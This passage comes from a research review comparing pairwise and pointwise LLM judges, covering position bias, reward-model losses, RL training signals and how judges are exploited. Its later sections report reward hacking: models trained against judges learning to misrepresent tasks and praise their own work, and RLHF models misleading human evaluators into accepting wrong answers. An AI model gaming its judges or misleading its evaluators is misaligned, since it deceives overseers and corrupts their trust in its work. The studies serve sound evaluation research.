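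That contradiction can arise without a mistake if the judge can't detect small differences. Suppose three essays have true qualities of 5.0, 5.4 and 5.8, and the judge can detect only differences above 0.5. It will call each neighbouring pair equal but correctly prefer the best essay to the worst. The usual remedy for position bias also creates such ties, because it has the judge compare each pair in both orders and records a tie if the two verdicts disagree. When Wang and colleagues used the model's underlying probabilities to settle these cases, the rate of contradictions fell from 15.2% to 4.4%.

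A judge can be consistent without being accurate. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer will never produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that letting judges reason in writing before comparing answers made their verdicts more accurate but less consistent across sets of three answers. Scoring each answer separately prevents cycles, because numbers always have an order, but that order may be wrong.

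### When separate scores do as well or better

Averaging a judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, can break many ties, so scoring answers one at a time this way might match comparison. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested this on political texts in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*. Their models judged how strongly survey answers expressed fear of immigration, how negative campaign advertisements were, and how much members of Congress were grandstanding in hearings.

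The models either compared each pair of texts in both orders or scored each text alone from 1 to 9, with the possible scores averaged in proportion to their probability. The table shows how well each method's ranking correlated with the human ranking when the prompt included five examples.

| Texts | Qwen-2.5-72B, comparing | Qwen-2.5-72B, scoring | Llama-3.1-8B, comparing | Llama-3.1-8B, scoring |
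|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Negative advertising | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Grandstanding | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.61 |

Scoring did better in every row, even though the human ranking came from pairwise comparisons. But for Qwen-2.5-72B, comparison gave more accurate distances between texts on two of the three tasks. Comparison also generally did better when Licht and colleagues used the scores as the models wrote them, without averaging.

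Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025), in *MENLO*, found a large advantage in showing judges two answers together. They had language models grade chatbot responses in 47 language varieties from 1 to 5 on qualities such as fluency and tone, then inferred a winner from the grades instead of asking the models to choose one. GPT-4.1's results (one response better, the other better, or a tie) matched those from human grades in 42% of pairs when it graded the responses separately and 59% when it graded them side by side. Its grades also became more accurate, and all eight models tested improved in both ways.

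The two studies agree more than they appear to. In both, comparison beat separate scores when the researchers used the scores as written. Licht and colleagues reversed that result by averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, which Whitehouse and colleagues did not try. This may explain much of why the studies rank the two methods differently.

It less convincingly explains why grades became more accurate in MENLO, where the second response may have shown the judge what a 3 or a 5 looks like. Detailed rubrics gave a similar benefit, since they helped much more when judges graded responses separately than when they graded them together. The human annotators had also seen both responses side by side, so their grades may depend partly on a contrast that a judge can't see when given only one response. Each MENLO pair also answers the same prompt, so the differences between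 the responses can show the judge what to look for. The differences between two campaign advertisements about different candidates are less useful for this.

Neither study directly tests finding correct answers. MENLO's closest category covers factual accuracy about local matters, such as how families celebrate a holiday. Judges did worst in this category, even when they saw both responses, and further training in judging pairs hardly helped. A comparison can show that two responses disagree about a custom, but the judge still needs to know which is right.

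Comparison can also draw attention to a difference that should not matter. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), adding silence to a recording barely changed one judge's scores when it rated each version separately, but when it compared the two versions, it strongly preferred the one without the added silence.

### High accuracy on pairs, little help with selection

In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges that do well on benchmark pairs can also choose the best of ten answers. Their benchmark, JETTS, covers mathematics, code and instruction following. For each question, the model produces one default answer by always taking the most likely next token, and nine others by random sampling. The researchers measured helpfulness, which is like recovery (the share of the possible improvement that a judge achieves) but measures improvement over the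 default answer instead of a random pick.

If the default succeeds 60% of the time, a perfect choice 80% and the judge's choice 58%, helpfulness is (58 − 60) / (80 − 60), or −0.1, so the user would have done better without the judge. Questions on which all ten answers are wrong don't lower a judge's score, because no judge could have picked a correct answer.

On RewardBench, a popular benchmark of answer pairs, the small version of the judge Skywork-Critic was only about 4% less accurate than the large one. On JETTS, the small version scored 0.04 for helpfulness and the large one 0.18. Most judges had negative helpfulness on code. On two sets of mathematics problems, no judge reliably beat a majority vote on the final answer.

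Zhou and colleagues suggest that RewardBench is easier partly because the two answers in a pair come from different models, so style or formatting can reveal which is better. In JETTS, all ten answers come from the same model.

Choosing among ten answers also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, counts a selection as successful only if the right answer scores higher than every alternative. If a judge is right in 90% of pairs that contain one correct and one wrong answer, and its errors are independent, it will put a single correct answer above all nine wrong ones only 39% of the time. In an all-pairs tournament, the correct answer can lose a comparison and still win overall.

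Comparison still did better than separate scores on seven of the eight JETTS datasets, because judges that rated answers from 1 to 5 often gave many of them the same top mark. A judge with negative helpfulness could also still have done better than chance, since a random pick had a helpfulness of −0.19. That figure is below zero because the default answer is usually better than a sampled one. The judges were models from 2024 with at most 70 billion parameters. Singh and colleagues later found that comparison did improve the selection of code with newer models, so the poor results on code may be due more to those judges than to comparison.

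## Should models be trained on comparisons or on correctness labels?

An answer key can supply two kinds of training data. Suppose a model writes four answers to a problem and one is correct. A developer can label each answer correct or incorrect, which gives four labels, or pair the correct answer with each of the others, which gives three comparisons with a known winner. Either kind can train a reward model, but the resulting scores mean different things.

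### The missing zero point

Let r(x, y) be the number that a reward model gives to answer y to question x. To train the model on comparisons, a developer adjusts it so that the Bradley–Terry formula gives the known results a higher probability. The quantity that training reduces is called the loss. For a pair with winner w and loser l, it is

loss = −log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

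If the winner's reward is 5 and the loser's is 4, the loss is −log σ(1), or about 0.31. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the loss, as with all Bradley–Terry scores. The two answers in a pair always belong to the same question, so we could add a different constant for each question, say 100 for one and −7 for another, without changing the loss on any pair.

Suppose a reward model scores the correct answer 5 and the wrong one 4 on one question, and scores the correct answer 2 and the wrong one 1 on another. Both comparisons are right, but no single threshold separates correct answers from wrong ones, because the wrong answer with a 4 outscores the correct one with a 2. Subtracting 3 from both rewards on the first question would fix this, since both correct answers would then score 2 and both wrong ones 1. But the loss is 0.31 per pair either way, so training on these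 pairs doesn't favour the version with a usable threshold. A real model computes all its rewards with the same weights, so similar questions may end up on similar scales, but the loss doesn't ensure this.

A classifier trained on correctness labels can use the same network. It treats σ(r) as the probability that the answer is correct, so its loss is −log σ(r) for a correct answer and −log(1 − σ(r)) for a wrong one. With rewards of 5 and 2 for the correct answers and 4 and 1 for the wrong ones, the average loss is 1.37, mostly because of the wrong answer with a 4. Changing the rewards to 0.5 for both correct answers and −0.5 for both wrong ones lowers the average to 0.47 but leaves the comparison loss at 0.31. The labels therefore fix the zero point, so a reward of 0 means a 50% chance of being correct.

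A weakness of training on labels is that a model can reduce its loss by learning which questions are easy, without learning to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 90% of answers correct, and half are hard, with 10% correct. A classifier that gives every answer a 50% chance of being correct has an average loss of 0.69. If it learns only to recognise the easy questions, and gives their answers a 90% chance and all others 10%, its loss drops to 0.33, but it still can't choose between two answers to the same question. The comparison loss for the same scores would be 0.69, no better than guessing. A model trained on comparisons can reduce its loss only by finding differences between answers to the same question.

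### Comparisons for tasks with nothing to check

Developers first collected comparisons on a large scale for tasks that had no answer key. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train simulated robots to do things that people can recognise but can't easily demonstrate or define with a formula, such as a backflip. Contractors watched two clips of one or two seconds each and picked the better one, called them equal or said they couldn't compare them. Each judgement took three to five seconds on average. The researchers found that people could compare clips more easily than score them in some tasks, and that comparisons were as useful for training as scores.

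A reward model then replaced the contractors, who could judge less than 1% of what the robots did. Christiano and colleagues noted that the comparisons didn't determine the absolute level of the model's rewards, so they shifted the rewards to average zero. Such rewards are enough to improve a robot's backflips, but they don't show when a backflip is good enough.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* assumes that people choose at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted chance of any result at 95%. The cap limits the damage from a mistaken comparison. If a model scores the item marked worse 10 points above the other, the loss on that pair is about 3 instead of about 10. The same precaution could help with answer keys and test suites, since they contain errors too.

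Public datasets had either comparisons or ratings, on different answers, so it was hard to tell which trained better reward models. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both for the same answers. Annotators read two responses to a prompt, rated each for helpfulness on a five-point scale, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B on each kind of data and tested them on RewardBench, whose reasoning category consists of correct and incorrect answers to mathematics and coding problems.

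| Training data | RewardBench overall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% | 95.8% |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5% | 97.9% |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% | 96.7% |

The weighted version multiplies the loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to how much better the winner was. With this weighting, comparisons and ratings did about equally well overall, and training on both did slightly better. One likely reason is that ratings miss small differences: when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. On the reasoning category, training on winners alone did best, but another version of the comparison loss scored only 94.8%. The choice of loss therefore mattered more than the choice between ratings and comparisons. The annotators also saw both responses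 when rating them, so the ratings weren't pure absolute judgements.

The two kinds of score differed more in what they could be used for. Models trained on ratings gave scores that usually stayed between 0 and 4, where 4 meant perfectly helpful. The rewards from the best comparison-trained model ranged from −33.5 to 2.65, and Wang and colleagues advise using such rewards only to rank responses to the same prompt. They also let annotators declare both responses invalid, as when two responses gave the time in Singapore as 8 pm and 10 pm when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. The correct answer is 4 or 5 am the next day. The researchers left these judgements out of the training data, although a scale needs them to have a pass mark.

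These reward models learned from comparisons but still scored one response at a time. The researchers also trained models to read both responses and name the better one, but these did worse, scoring at most 90.0% overall and 90.9% on reasoning. The type of training label and the number of responses a judge reads at once are therefore separate choices. PairJudge RM, which Liu and colleagues trained for mathematics, has the opposite design. It reads two solutions but learns from a correctness label for each.

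### The same pairs, two kinds of judge

A fair test of whether a judge should see one response or two requires training both kinds of judge on the same data. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *J1*, using 22,000 pairs of responses. About 5,000 were pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, where one solution reached the known answer and the other did not. The rest were pairs of responses to chat prompts, where the researchers produced the worse response by having a model answer a distorted version of the prompt.

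Both judges reason in writing before they decide. The pairwise judge picks a winner and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. The pointwise judge scores each response separately from 0 to 10, to one decimal place, and gets a reward of 1 if the better response scores higher. Only the order of the scores affects the reward, so scores of 9 and 8 get the same reward as 3 and 2. The reward therefore doesn't set a zero point here either, even though the scores look absolute.

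The table shows results on about 12,700 pairs of responses to questions with checkable answers. The third row, calculated from the published figures, averages the pairwise judge's accuracy in the two orders and counts each of the pointwise judge's ties as half right.

| | Pairwise, 8B | Pointwise, 8B | Pairwise, 70B | Pointwise, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with flips and ties as failures | 39.1% | 53.8% | 61.2% | 65.0% |
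| Flips (pairwise) or ties (pointwise) | 36.8% | 9.4% | 21.9% | 13.7% |
| Right, when a choice is required | 58.8% | 58.5% | 72.6% | 71.9% |
| Right, after 32 repeats | 61.9% | 60.7% | 73.7% | 74.8% |

The pointwise judges do better on the strict measure in the first row because it requires a pairwise judge to pick the correct response in both orders. This is Whitehouse and colleagues' main argument for pointwise judges. But someone who only needs to choose a response gets almost the same accuracy from either kind of judge, whether using one judgement or 32.

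The averages hide a large difference on code. After 32 repeats, the larger pointwise judge was right on 81.9% of programming pairs and the pairwise judge on 66.5%. Repetition raised the pointwise judge's accuracy from 60.7%, partly by breaking ties, but hardly helped the pairwise judge, which started at 66.0%. If all 32 comparisons showed the programs in the same order, voting couldn't have removed any position bias. On mathematics, the pairwise judges did better, by 5 points for the small model and half a point for the large one.

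Training can reduce position bias directly. In one version, the small pairwise judge got a reward only if it was right in both orders. The share of pairs where swapping the order flipped its verdict fell from 36.8% to 28.7%, and the share it judged correctly in both orders rose from 39.1% to 43.9%. But its accuracy in a single order stayed at about 58%, because the share of remaining pairs, mostly those it got wrong in both orders, also rose, from about 24% to 27%.

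### Rewards from checks and rewards from wins

A developer who can check a model's answers automatically doesn't need a reward model to train it. In reinforcement learning from checked answers, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with training for open-ended chat, where a reward model or judge usually assesses answers without a reference answer.

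Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage, which in a common version of the method is

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens often on hard problems. A model that succeeds 10% of the time fails all eight attempts 43% of the time, and one that succeeds 1% of the time fails all eight 92% of the time.

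Comparisons can provide a signal in these groups. In the method that Yu analyses, each attempt's advantage depends on how often it beats the others. For a group of G answers, this gives

advantage = (wins − losses) / (G − 1)

When a judge ranks eight answers without ties, the top-ranked answer gets +1, the next three get +0.71, +0.43 and +0.14, and so on down to −1. These scores are the same whether all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, so training reinforces the best-looking wrong answer in an all-wrong group as much as it would the best correct answer in an all-correct one.

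The extra signal comes entirely from how the judge ranks correct answers against each other and wrong answers against each other. Suppose the judge always prefers a correct answer to a wrong one and calls every other pair a tie. With two correct answers out of eight, each correct answer has six wins and a tie, for an advantage of 6/7, or 0.86. Each wrong answer has two losses and five ties, for −2/7, or −0.29. These are the correctness advantages, 0.75 and −0.25, multiplied by 8/7. With eight wrong answers, every pair is a tie and there is no signal, just as with correctness labels.

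Ranking the wrong answers also affects groups that contain correct ones. If the judge puts the two correct answers first and ranks the six wrong ones below them without ties, the two best wrong answers still get +0.43 and +0.14. Training then reinforces these two wrong answers, even though the judge made no mistake in comparing correct answers with wrong ones.

### When a wrong answer deserves credit

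Reinforcing a wrong answer is useful if it brings the model closer to a correct one. Suppose all eight programs for the run-of-letters problem fail, one because of an off-by-one error and the others because they solve the wrong problem. If the judge ranks the off-by-one program first, the model will write more programs like it, and some of them will probably have the right index. The tests can then reward the correct ones.

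The same reward could do harm on the competition problem that asks for the smallest value of xyz. If all eight solutions reach 576 by assuming that x, y and z are all greater than 1, the most convincing may be the one that states this assumption most smoothly. Reinforcing that solution makes the assumption more common and the model less likely to find the correct value, 1/576. A correctness reward would leave the model unchanged until one of its solutions was correct.

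Yu tested whether a judge can rank failures well enough for its rankings to be used in training, using a version of the LunarLander simulation in which the craft must land on the left half of the pad. The usual reward formula ignores this requirement. A small Gemini model read descriptions of the attempts and ranked them. Before training, it picked the left landing in 98% of pairs that had one landing on each side. But in the first experiment, the craft crashed in every attempt of all five training runs. Early in training, almost every comparison was between two crashes, and the descriptions left out the craft's speed and whether its legs had touched the ground, so the judge couldn't tell a near-landing from a high-speed impact.

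With these details added, all five runs learned the new requirement. Of the attempts that didn't crash, 97% to 100% ended on the left, compared with 52% for training on the usual formula. However, only 27% of attempts landed, against 92% when the simulator supplied the comparisons. Ranking failures can therefore teach a model to succeed, but only if the ranking reflects how close each failure was to success. The Gemini judge was still near chance, at 53%, on pairs of crashes that were almost equally bad.

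Yu also shows that training can tolerate mistakes on close pairs. When about a quarter of the comparisons were wrong, the basic method's final score on the ordinary landing task fell from 262 to 70 if the errors were spread evenly, but only to 258 if they were concentrated on pairs with nearly equal outcomes. This is less reassuring when answers are either correct or incorrect, because the rewards in a mixed pair always differ by 1, however similar the two answers look. A judge that errs on similar-looking answers can therefore prefer the incorrect one.

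### One model that solves and compares

Singh and colleagues combine comparison with correctness labels in a training method called V1-PairRL. A single model learns both to write programs and to judge them in pairs. For each problem, it writes four programs, runs of the test suite label them, and the model then makes four judgements of pairs drawn from its own programs. Training maximises

total objective = solving objective + λ × judging objective

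with λ = 1, so both tasks count equally. A program gets a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. When judging, the model scores both programs from 1 to 10. Let v be a program's score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let y be 1 if the program is correct and 0 if it isn't. Each program contributes

1 − |v − y| if |v − y| is at most 0.2, and 0 otherwise

and the judging reward is the average over the two programs. If the model gives a correct program 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, the reward is 0.9. If it gives them 0.7 and 0.3, it has ranked them correctly but gets nothing. The reward depends on correctness instead of order, so the scores have a fixed zero point. To test the value of pairs, the researchers also trained V1-PointRL, which gets the same kind of reward for scoring one program at a time.

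| | Judge reads one answer | Judge reads two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from comparisons | Bradley–Terry reward model, pointwise J1 | Pairwise J1 |
| Learns from correctness labels | Outcome reward model, V1-PointRL | PairJudge RM, V1-PairRL |

The 0.2 limit guards against a failure the researchers call the "safe bet" collapse. Without the limit, a model that scores every program 0.5 always gets a reward of 0.5 and is never badly wrong, but its scores are useless. With the limit, only scores near 0 or 1 earn a reward. In the pointwise version, removing the limit also made the model worse at writing programs.

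The limit doesn't produce calibrated probabilities. If the model estimates that a program has a 60% chance of being correct, the average reward is 0.6 for a score of 1, 0.4 for a score of 0, and zero for a score of 0.6. The model therefore does best by giving a score of 1 to any program that is more likely correct than incorrect. These scores may separate correct programs from incorrect ones, but they don't show the model's estimated probabilities.

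The other failure could occur if the model also judged pairs of wrong programs. It could then drift towards writing blank or obviously broken ones, because it could easily score them near 0 and get almost the full judging reward. The solving reward wouldn't prevent this, since each program has an advantage of zero when all four fail. Singh and colleagues therefore train the model only on pairs with at least one correct program.

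Under this rule, the model never trains on pairs of two wrong programs, which are the most common kind of pair on hard problems, so it could learn to assume that at least one program in each pair deserves a high score. The experiments measure how well the model selects programs, so they don't show whether it can reject both when both are wrong.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 24,000 coding problems. In the ordinary reinforcement learning baseline, all eight outputs per problem were programs, so the total number of outputs was the same.

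| Benchmark | Lead over V1-PointRL, selecting from 16 programs | Lead over ordinary training, one program |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench-v5 | 6.5 points | 2.9 points |
| LiveCodeBench-v6 | 6.8 points | 2.7 points |
| CodeContests | 7.3 points | 8.7 points |

The last column is more surprising because it involves no selection. Learning to judge pairs made the model better at writing programs, even though it practised writing only half as many per problem. Training the baseline for longer with fewer programs per problem didn't produce the same improvement. Results were worse on all three benchmarks when the model judged pairs of programs that the original model had written before training began, instead of its own latest programs.

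V1-PairRL's lead over V1-PointRL is weaker evidence that training on pairs produces better judges. On CodeContests, V1-PairRL's single programs were about 6 points better than V1-PointRL's, so most of the 7.3-point lead may come from having better programs to choose from. V1-PairRL also made 32 comparisons to choose among its 16 programs, while V1-PointRL scored each program once. In J1, where both kinds of judge assessed the same answers, their overall accuracy was almost equal, and the pointwise judges gained most from repetition on code. A clearer test would have both V1 models choose from the same programs using the same amount of computation.

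## Which method is easier to exploit?

A judge that favors confident prose will sometimes prefer a wrong answer because it sounds confident. This does limited harm if such answers are rare and nobody has selected answers to please the judge, but exploitation makes them common. Suppose 2% of a model's wrong answers have some feature that the judge rates above everything else. Among sixteen wrong answers, there is a 28% chance that at least one has the feature, in which case the judge will pick one that does. If a developer then rewards the model for the answers the judge picks, the feature spreads with every round of training, even if nobody intends it. Singh and colleagues had to guard against a version of this in V1-PairRL, where a model could have gained judging rewards by writing obviously broken programs.

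A method's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how well it resists exploitation, which depends on how the judge treats the unusual answers that selection or training will find.

### Rules that a program can check

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether distractor features sway pairwise comparisons more than absolute scores. Each of its 400 prompts has a question and three formatting rules. In one, the question is whether the Arctic is very cold for most of the year, and the answer must use bullet points, include more than five capitalised words, and avoid "yes" and "no". A program can check rules like these, and the researchers told the judges to assess only whether responses followed them.

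For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote an answer that followed all three rules, then rewrote it to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering. The rewrites were meant to follow the rules equally well, so the right verdict was a tie. Four open models acted as judges. In comparisons, they could choose A, B or a tie, and the researchers combined the results from showing the answers in both orders. For scores, the researchers averaged the marks from 1 to 7, weighting each by the judge's probability for it.

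| Judge | Ties when comparing | Ties when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.3% | 88.0% |

When comparing two answers, the judges almost always picked a winner and tended to favour the rewritten answer. Assertiveness had the most effect on the larger models, while the smaller ones often preferred long-winded answers.

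A preference between two equally good answers does little harm, so the researchers also paired an answer that followed every rule with one that broke one, two or three. Both methods usually ranked the rule-following answer first when the tone was unchanged. Making the rule-breaking answer more assertive sharply reduced the accuracy of comparisons, especially if that answer broke only one or two rules. The accuracy of scores hardly changed, and the assertive tone rarely earned the worse answer a higher score.

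### Rewriting the losing answer

Tripathi and colleagues also used MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with answers by six older models. Most of these answers can't be checked against rules, so the researchers measured how often a change of style changed the verdict. They recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer, and asked the judge again. They told o3-mini to keep every fact and every mistake. One original answer claims that a runner who overtakes the person in second place is now first, when the runner is actually second. The assertive rewrite keeps this mistake and calls the position "unequivocally first".

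The judges changed their preference in about 35% of pairs when comparing and about 9% when scoring. The gap was widest for Llama-3.3-70B with assertive rewrites, at 42.5% versus 7.0%.

These figures measure instability, not error, because a judge's first preference may have been wrong. The three kinds of rewriting had almost the same effect on comparisons (35.5%, 35.2% and 34.9%), although flattery and dense academic prose have little in common. Perhaps the judges responded to something all the rewrites shared, such as o3-mini's more polished writing. The experiment didn't include a neutral paraphrase by the same model, which would have shown how many changes came from rewriting alone.

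The researchers then tested whether a weak model could climb a leaderboard this way. They ranked the six models by each method, made the answers of the bottom three in each ranking more assertive, and ranked all six again. Under comparison, the bottom three were GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B, and they rose considerably. Under scoring, the bottom three moved less, but the original ranking was already wrong. Its bottom three were GPT-3.5, LLaMA-13B and GPT-4, which put GPT-4 below Alpaca-13B, a far weaker model.

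### What a tie can hide

High tie rates are good evidence of resistance to exploitation only if the judge can also tell good answers from bad ones. A judge that gives every answer a 7 would pass the tie test perfectly and never change its preference, but it would be useless. The test with rule-breaking answers partly addresses this problem, because the judge had to score the two answers differently and usually did. A judge could still give the same score to answers that differ less, as GPT-5 often did with chat answers in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*.

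The Arctic prompt shows how this could happen. Its assertive rewrite calls the region "no place for the faint of heart", which breaks the rule against the word "no". A judge that scores the two answers equally has therefore missed a violation. One example can't show how common such misses are, but it means some of the ties may be mistakes.

The researchers calculated scores as probability-weighted averages, which are almost never exactly equal, so the 93% tie rate presumably depends on rounding. Without rounding, the same judges might have shown a slight preference for the assertive answers.

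The study is also narrow. Its judges were open models from 2024. The researchers left out GPT models because of those models' strong position bias and because GPT-family models had written or edited the answers. The judges didn't reason in writing before giving a verdict. The only criterion with a known right answer was formatting, and noticing a missing keyword is much easier than finding an error in a proof.

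### Answers designed to look better than they are

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, had earlier found a similar weakness in comparisons. They tested judges on 319 adversarial pairs, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks attractive but departs from it, and on 1,131 ordinary pairs from MT-Bench. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human label.

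| Judge | Adversarial, scoring | Adversarial, comparing | Ordinary, scoring | Ordinary, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

Scoring did better than comparison on the adversarial pairs but worse on the ordinary ones. However, the researchers calculated the scores differently in the two tests. On the adversarial pairs, they averaged the possible scores, weighted by probability, which breaks ties. On MT-Bench, they used the scores as the judge wrote them. Averaging can remove much of comparison's advantage, so it may account for part of the reversal.

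The disadvantage of comparison on adversarial pairs also shrank as the judges improved. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than random guessing when it compared answers, and 16 points better when it scored them. For GPT-4o, scoring was better by less than 2 points, or six pairs out of 319.

Jeong and colleagues then had judges explain the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing, and read 100 explanations that ended in a wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the answer it chose, but gave the flaw too little weight against the answer's appeal. Comparing answers can help a judge find an error, but the judge may still prefer the livelier answer. This finding led the researchers to a remedy called PRePair, in which the judge analyses each answer separately before comparing them.

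### A contrary result

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, found that deliberate manipulation inflated scores much more easily than it swayed comparisons.

The results may be compatible if the methods fail under different kinds of pressure. Suppose a judge would give a correct answer 6.2 and a wrong one 5.9 on a scale from 1 to 7, but rounds both scores to 6. If a confident tone adds 0.4 to the wrong answer, its score rises to 6.3, which still rounds to 6. In a direct comparison, the same increase would make the judge choose the wrong answer instead of the correct one. Style may also have a larger effect in a comparison, because a confident answer seems more confident next to a plain one.

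Suppose another manipulation adds 3 points. The wrong answer then scores 7 and beats the correct one, so rounding gives no protection. By this arithmetic, the wrong answer would also win a comparison, so the result of Raina and colleagues needs a further explanation. Seeing an ordinary answer alongside the manipulated one might show the judge what a response to the question should look like, and make the manipulated one seem odd. This is plausible, but neither Tripathi and colleagues nor Jeong and colleagues tested it.

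The purpose of the judgement also matters. If all sixteen answers contain the same manipulation, its effect largely cancels out in a comparison, and the judge must choose on other grounds. Separate scores would all be too high by a similar amount, which might not affect the choice either. But a system that accepts any answer above a pass mark would accept all sixteen. Inflated scores are therefore most dangerous when the judge has to decide whether an answer passes, which a comparison can't do.

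### Are newer judges harder to mislead?

Newer judges are much better at recognising correct answers in pairs. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs labelled for correctness. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the judges that Tripathi and colleagues used, agreed with the labels 66% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each agreed with them about 96% of the time.

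The size of the gap a judge perceives may matter too, since a bonus for style is more likely to reverse a narrow lead than a wide one. In *RankJudge* (2026), judges scored good conversations and deliberately flawed ones separately. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the good ones more than four points higher on average, while the gap was less than one point for the three weakest judges.

Norman and colleagues also report that length bias has almost disappeared. On MT-Bench, the correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011 for every model. But these were ordinary answers, not ones padded to mislead a judge. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested some of the same models on pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose correlation in the other study was 0.0025, chose the longer answer more often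 than the shorter one by 40 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B did so by 44 points. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter answer slightly more often. A low correlation on ordinary pairs is therefore weak evidence that padding won't sway a judge.

Formatting had an even larger effect. Soumik gave judges pairs of texts with identical content, one in plain prose and the other with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points.

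| Judge | Margin in favour of markdown |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40 points |
| GPT-4o | 10 points |

Easier reading probably doesn't fully explain the model judges' preference for markdown. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose markdown only 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time.

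Norman and colleagues and Soumik tested only comparisons, so their results don't show whether scores would have been more robust. The nearest recent test of both methods is in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, which made speech recordings 6 decibels louder and changed nothing else. All five judges that compared recordings, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, favoured the louder version, with an average preference of 58%. Loudness affected scores less consistently. One judge gave both versions identical scores although it preferred the louder one in comparisons, and the changes in Gemini's scores were too small to rule out chance.

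This resembles the result of Tripathi and colleagues and is open to the same objection, because a scale too coarse to register loudness may also miss small differences in quality. The preference for the louder version was also modest, and human listeners shared it, choosing that version 61% of the time. The judges differed more from listeners on wording, preferring a more detailed version of the same sentence 71% of the time, compared with 55% for listeners.

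### Training against a judge

Rewriting answers once is a milder test than training a model against a judge, because a model in training can make thousands of attempts and keep whatever earns a reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models against judges that scored answers and against judges that compared them. They trained the judges on verdicts from a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then used that larger model as the standard for evaluating the finished models.

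When the judges gave verdicts without reasoning first, the models earned higher and higher rewards from them, but ratings from a separate judge, GPT-OSS-120B, eventually fell. When the judges reasoned in writing, GPT-OSS-120B's ratings kept rising. The researchers read the answers and found that the models had learned to misrepresent the task and praise their own work, which inflated the ratings from both GPT-OSS-120B and the judge used in training.

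Both methods were exploited. The reasoning judge that compared answers had agreed with GPT-OSS-120B on 94.8% of test pairs before training began, so high accuracy on ordinary pairs did not prevent exploitation.

The model trained on comparisons misled a new judge more successfully than the one trained on scores. On the harder prompts of Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares answers, a small Llama model scored 86.2% after training on comparisons, almost level with OpenAI's o3. The version trained on scores reached 39.1%. This doesn't establish that comparisons are easier to exploit, because the benchmark also uses comparisons, which gave the first model an advantage, and the two models were trained with judges of different sizes.

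### Approval and correctness

When developers can't check answers against facts, they may mistake exploitation for progress. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the difference in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known answers. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs. The researchers trained both on stand-ins for human approval, then asked people to judge whether the models' output was correct. People had three minutes per question and ten per program, and earned more for correct judgements.

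The researchers trained the question-answering model with each of two reward models, one trained on general comparisons from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's evaluations of answers and arguments for this task. For programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers people accepted, before | Wrong answers people accepted, after |
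|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general comparisons | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific evaluations | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

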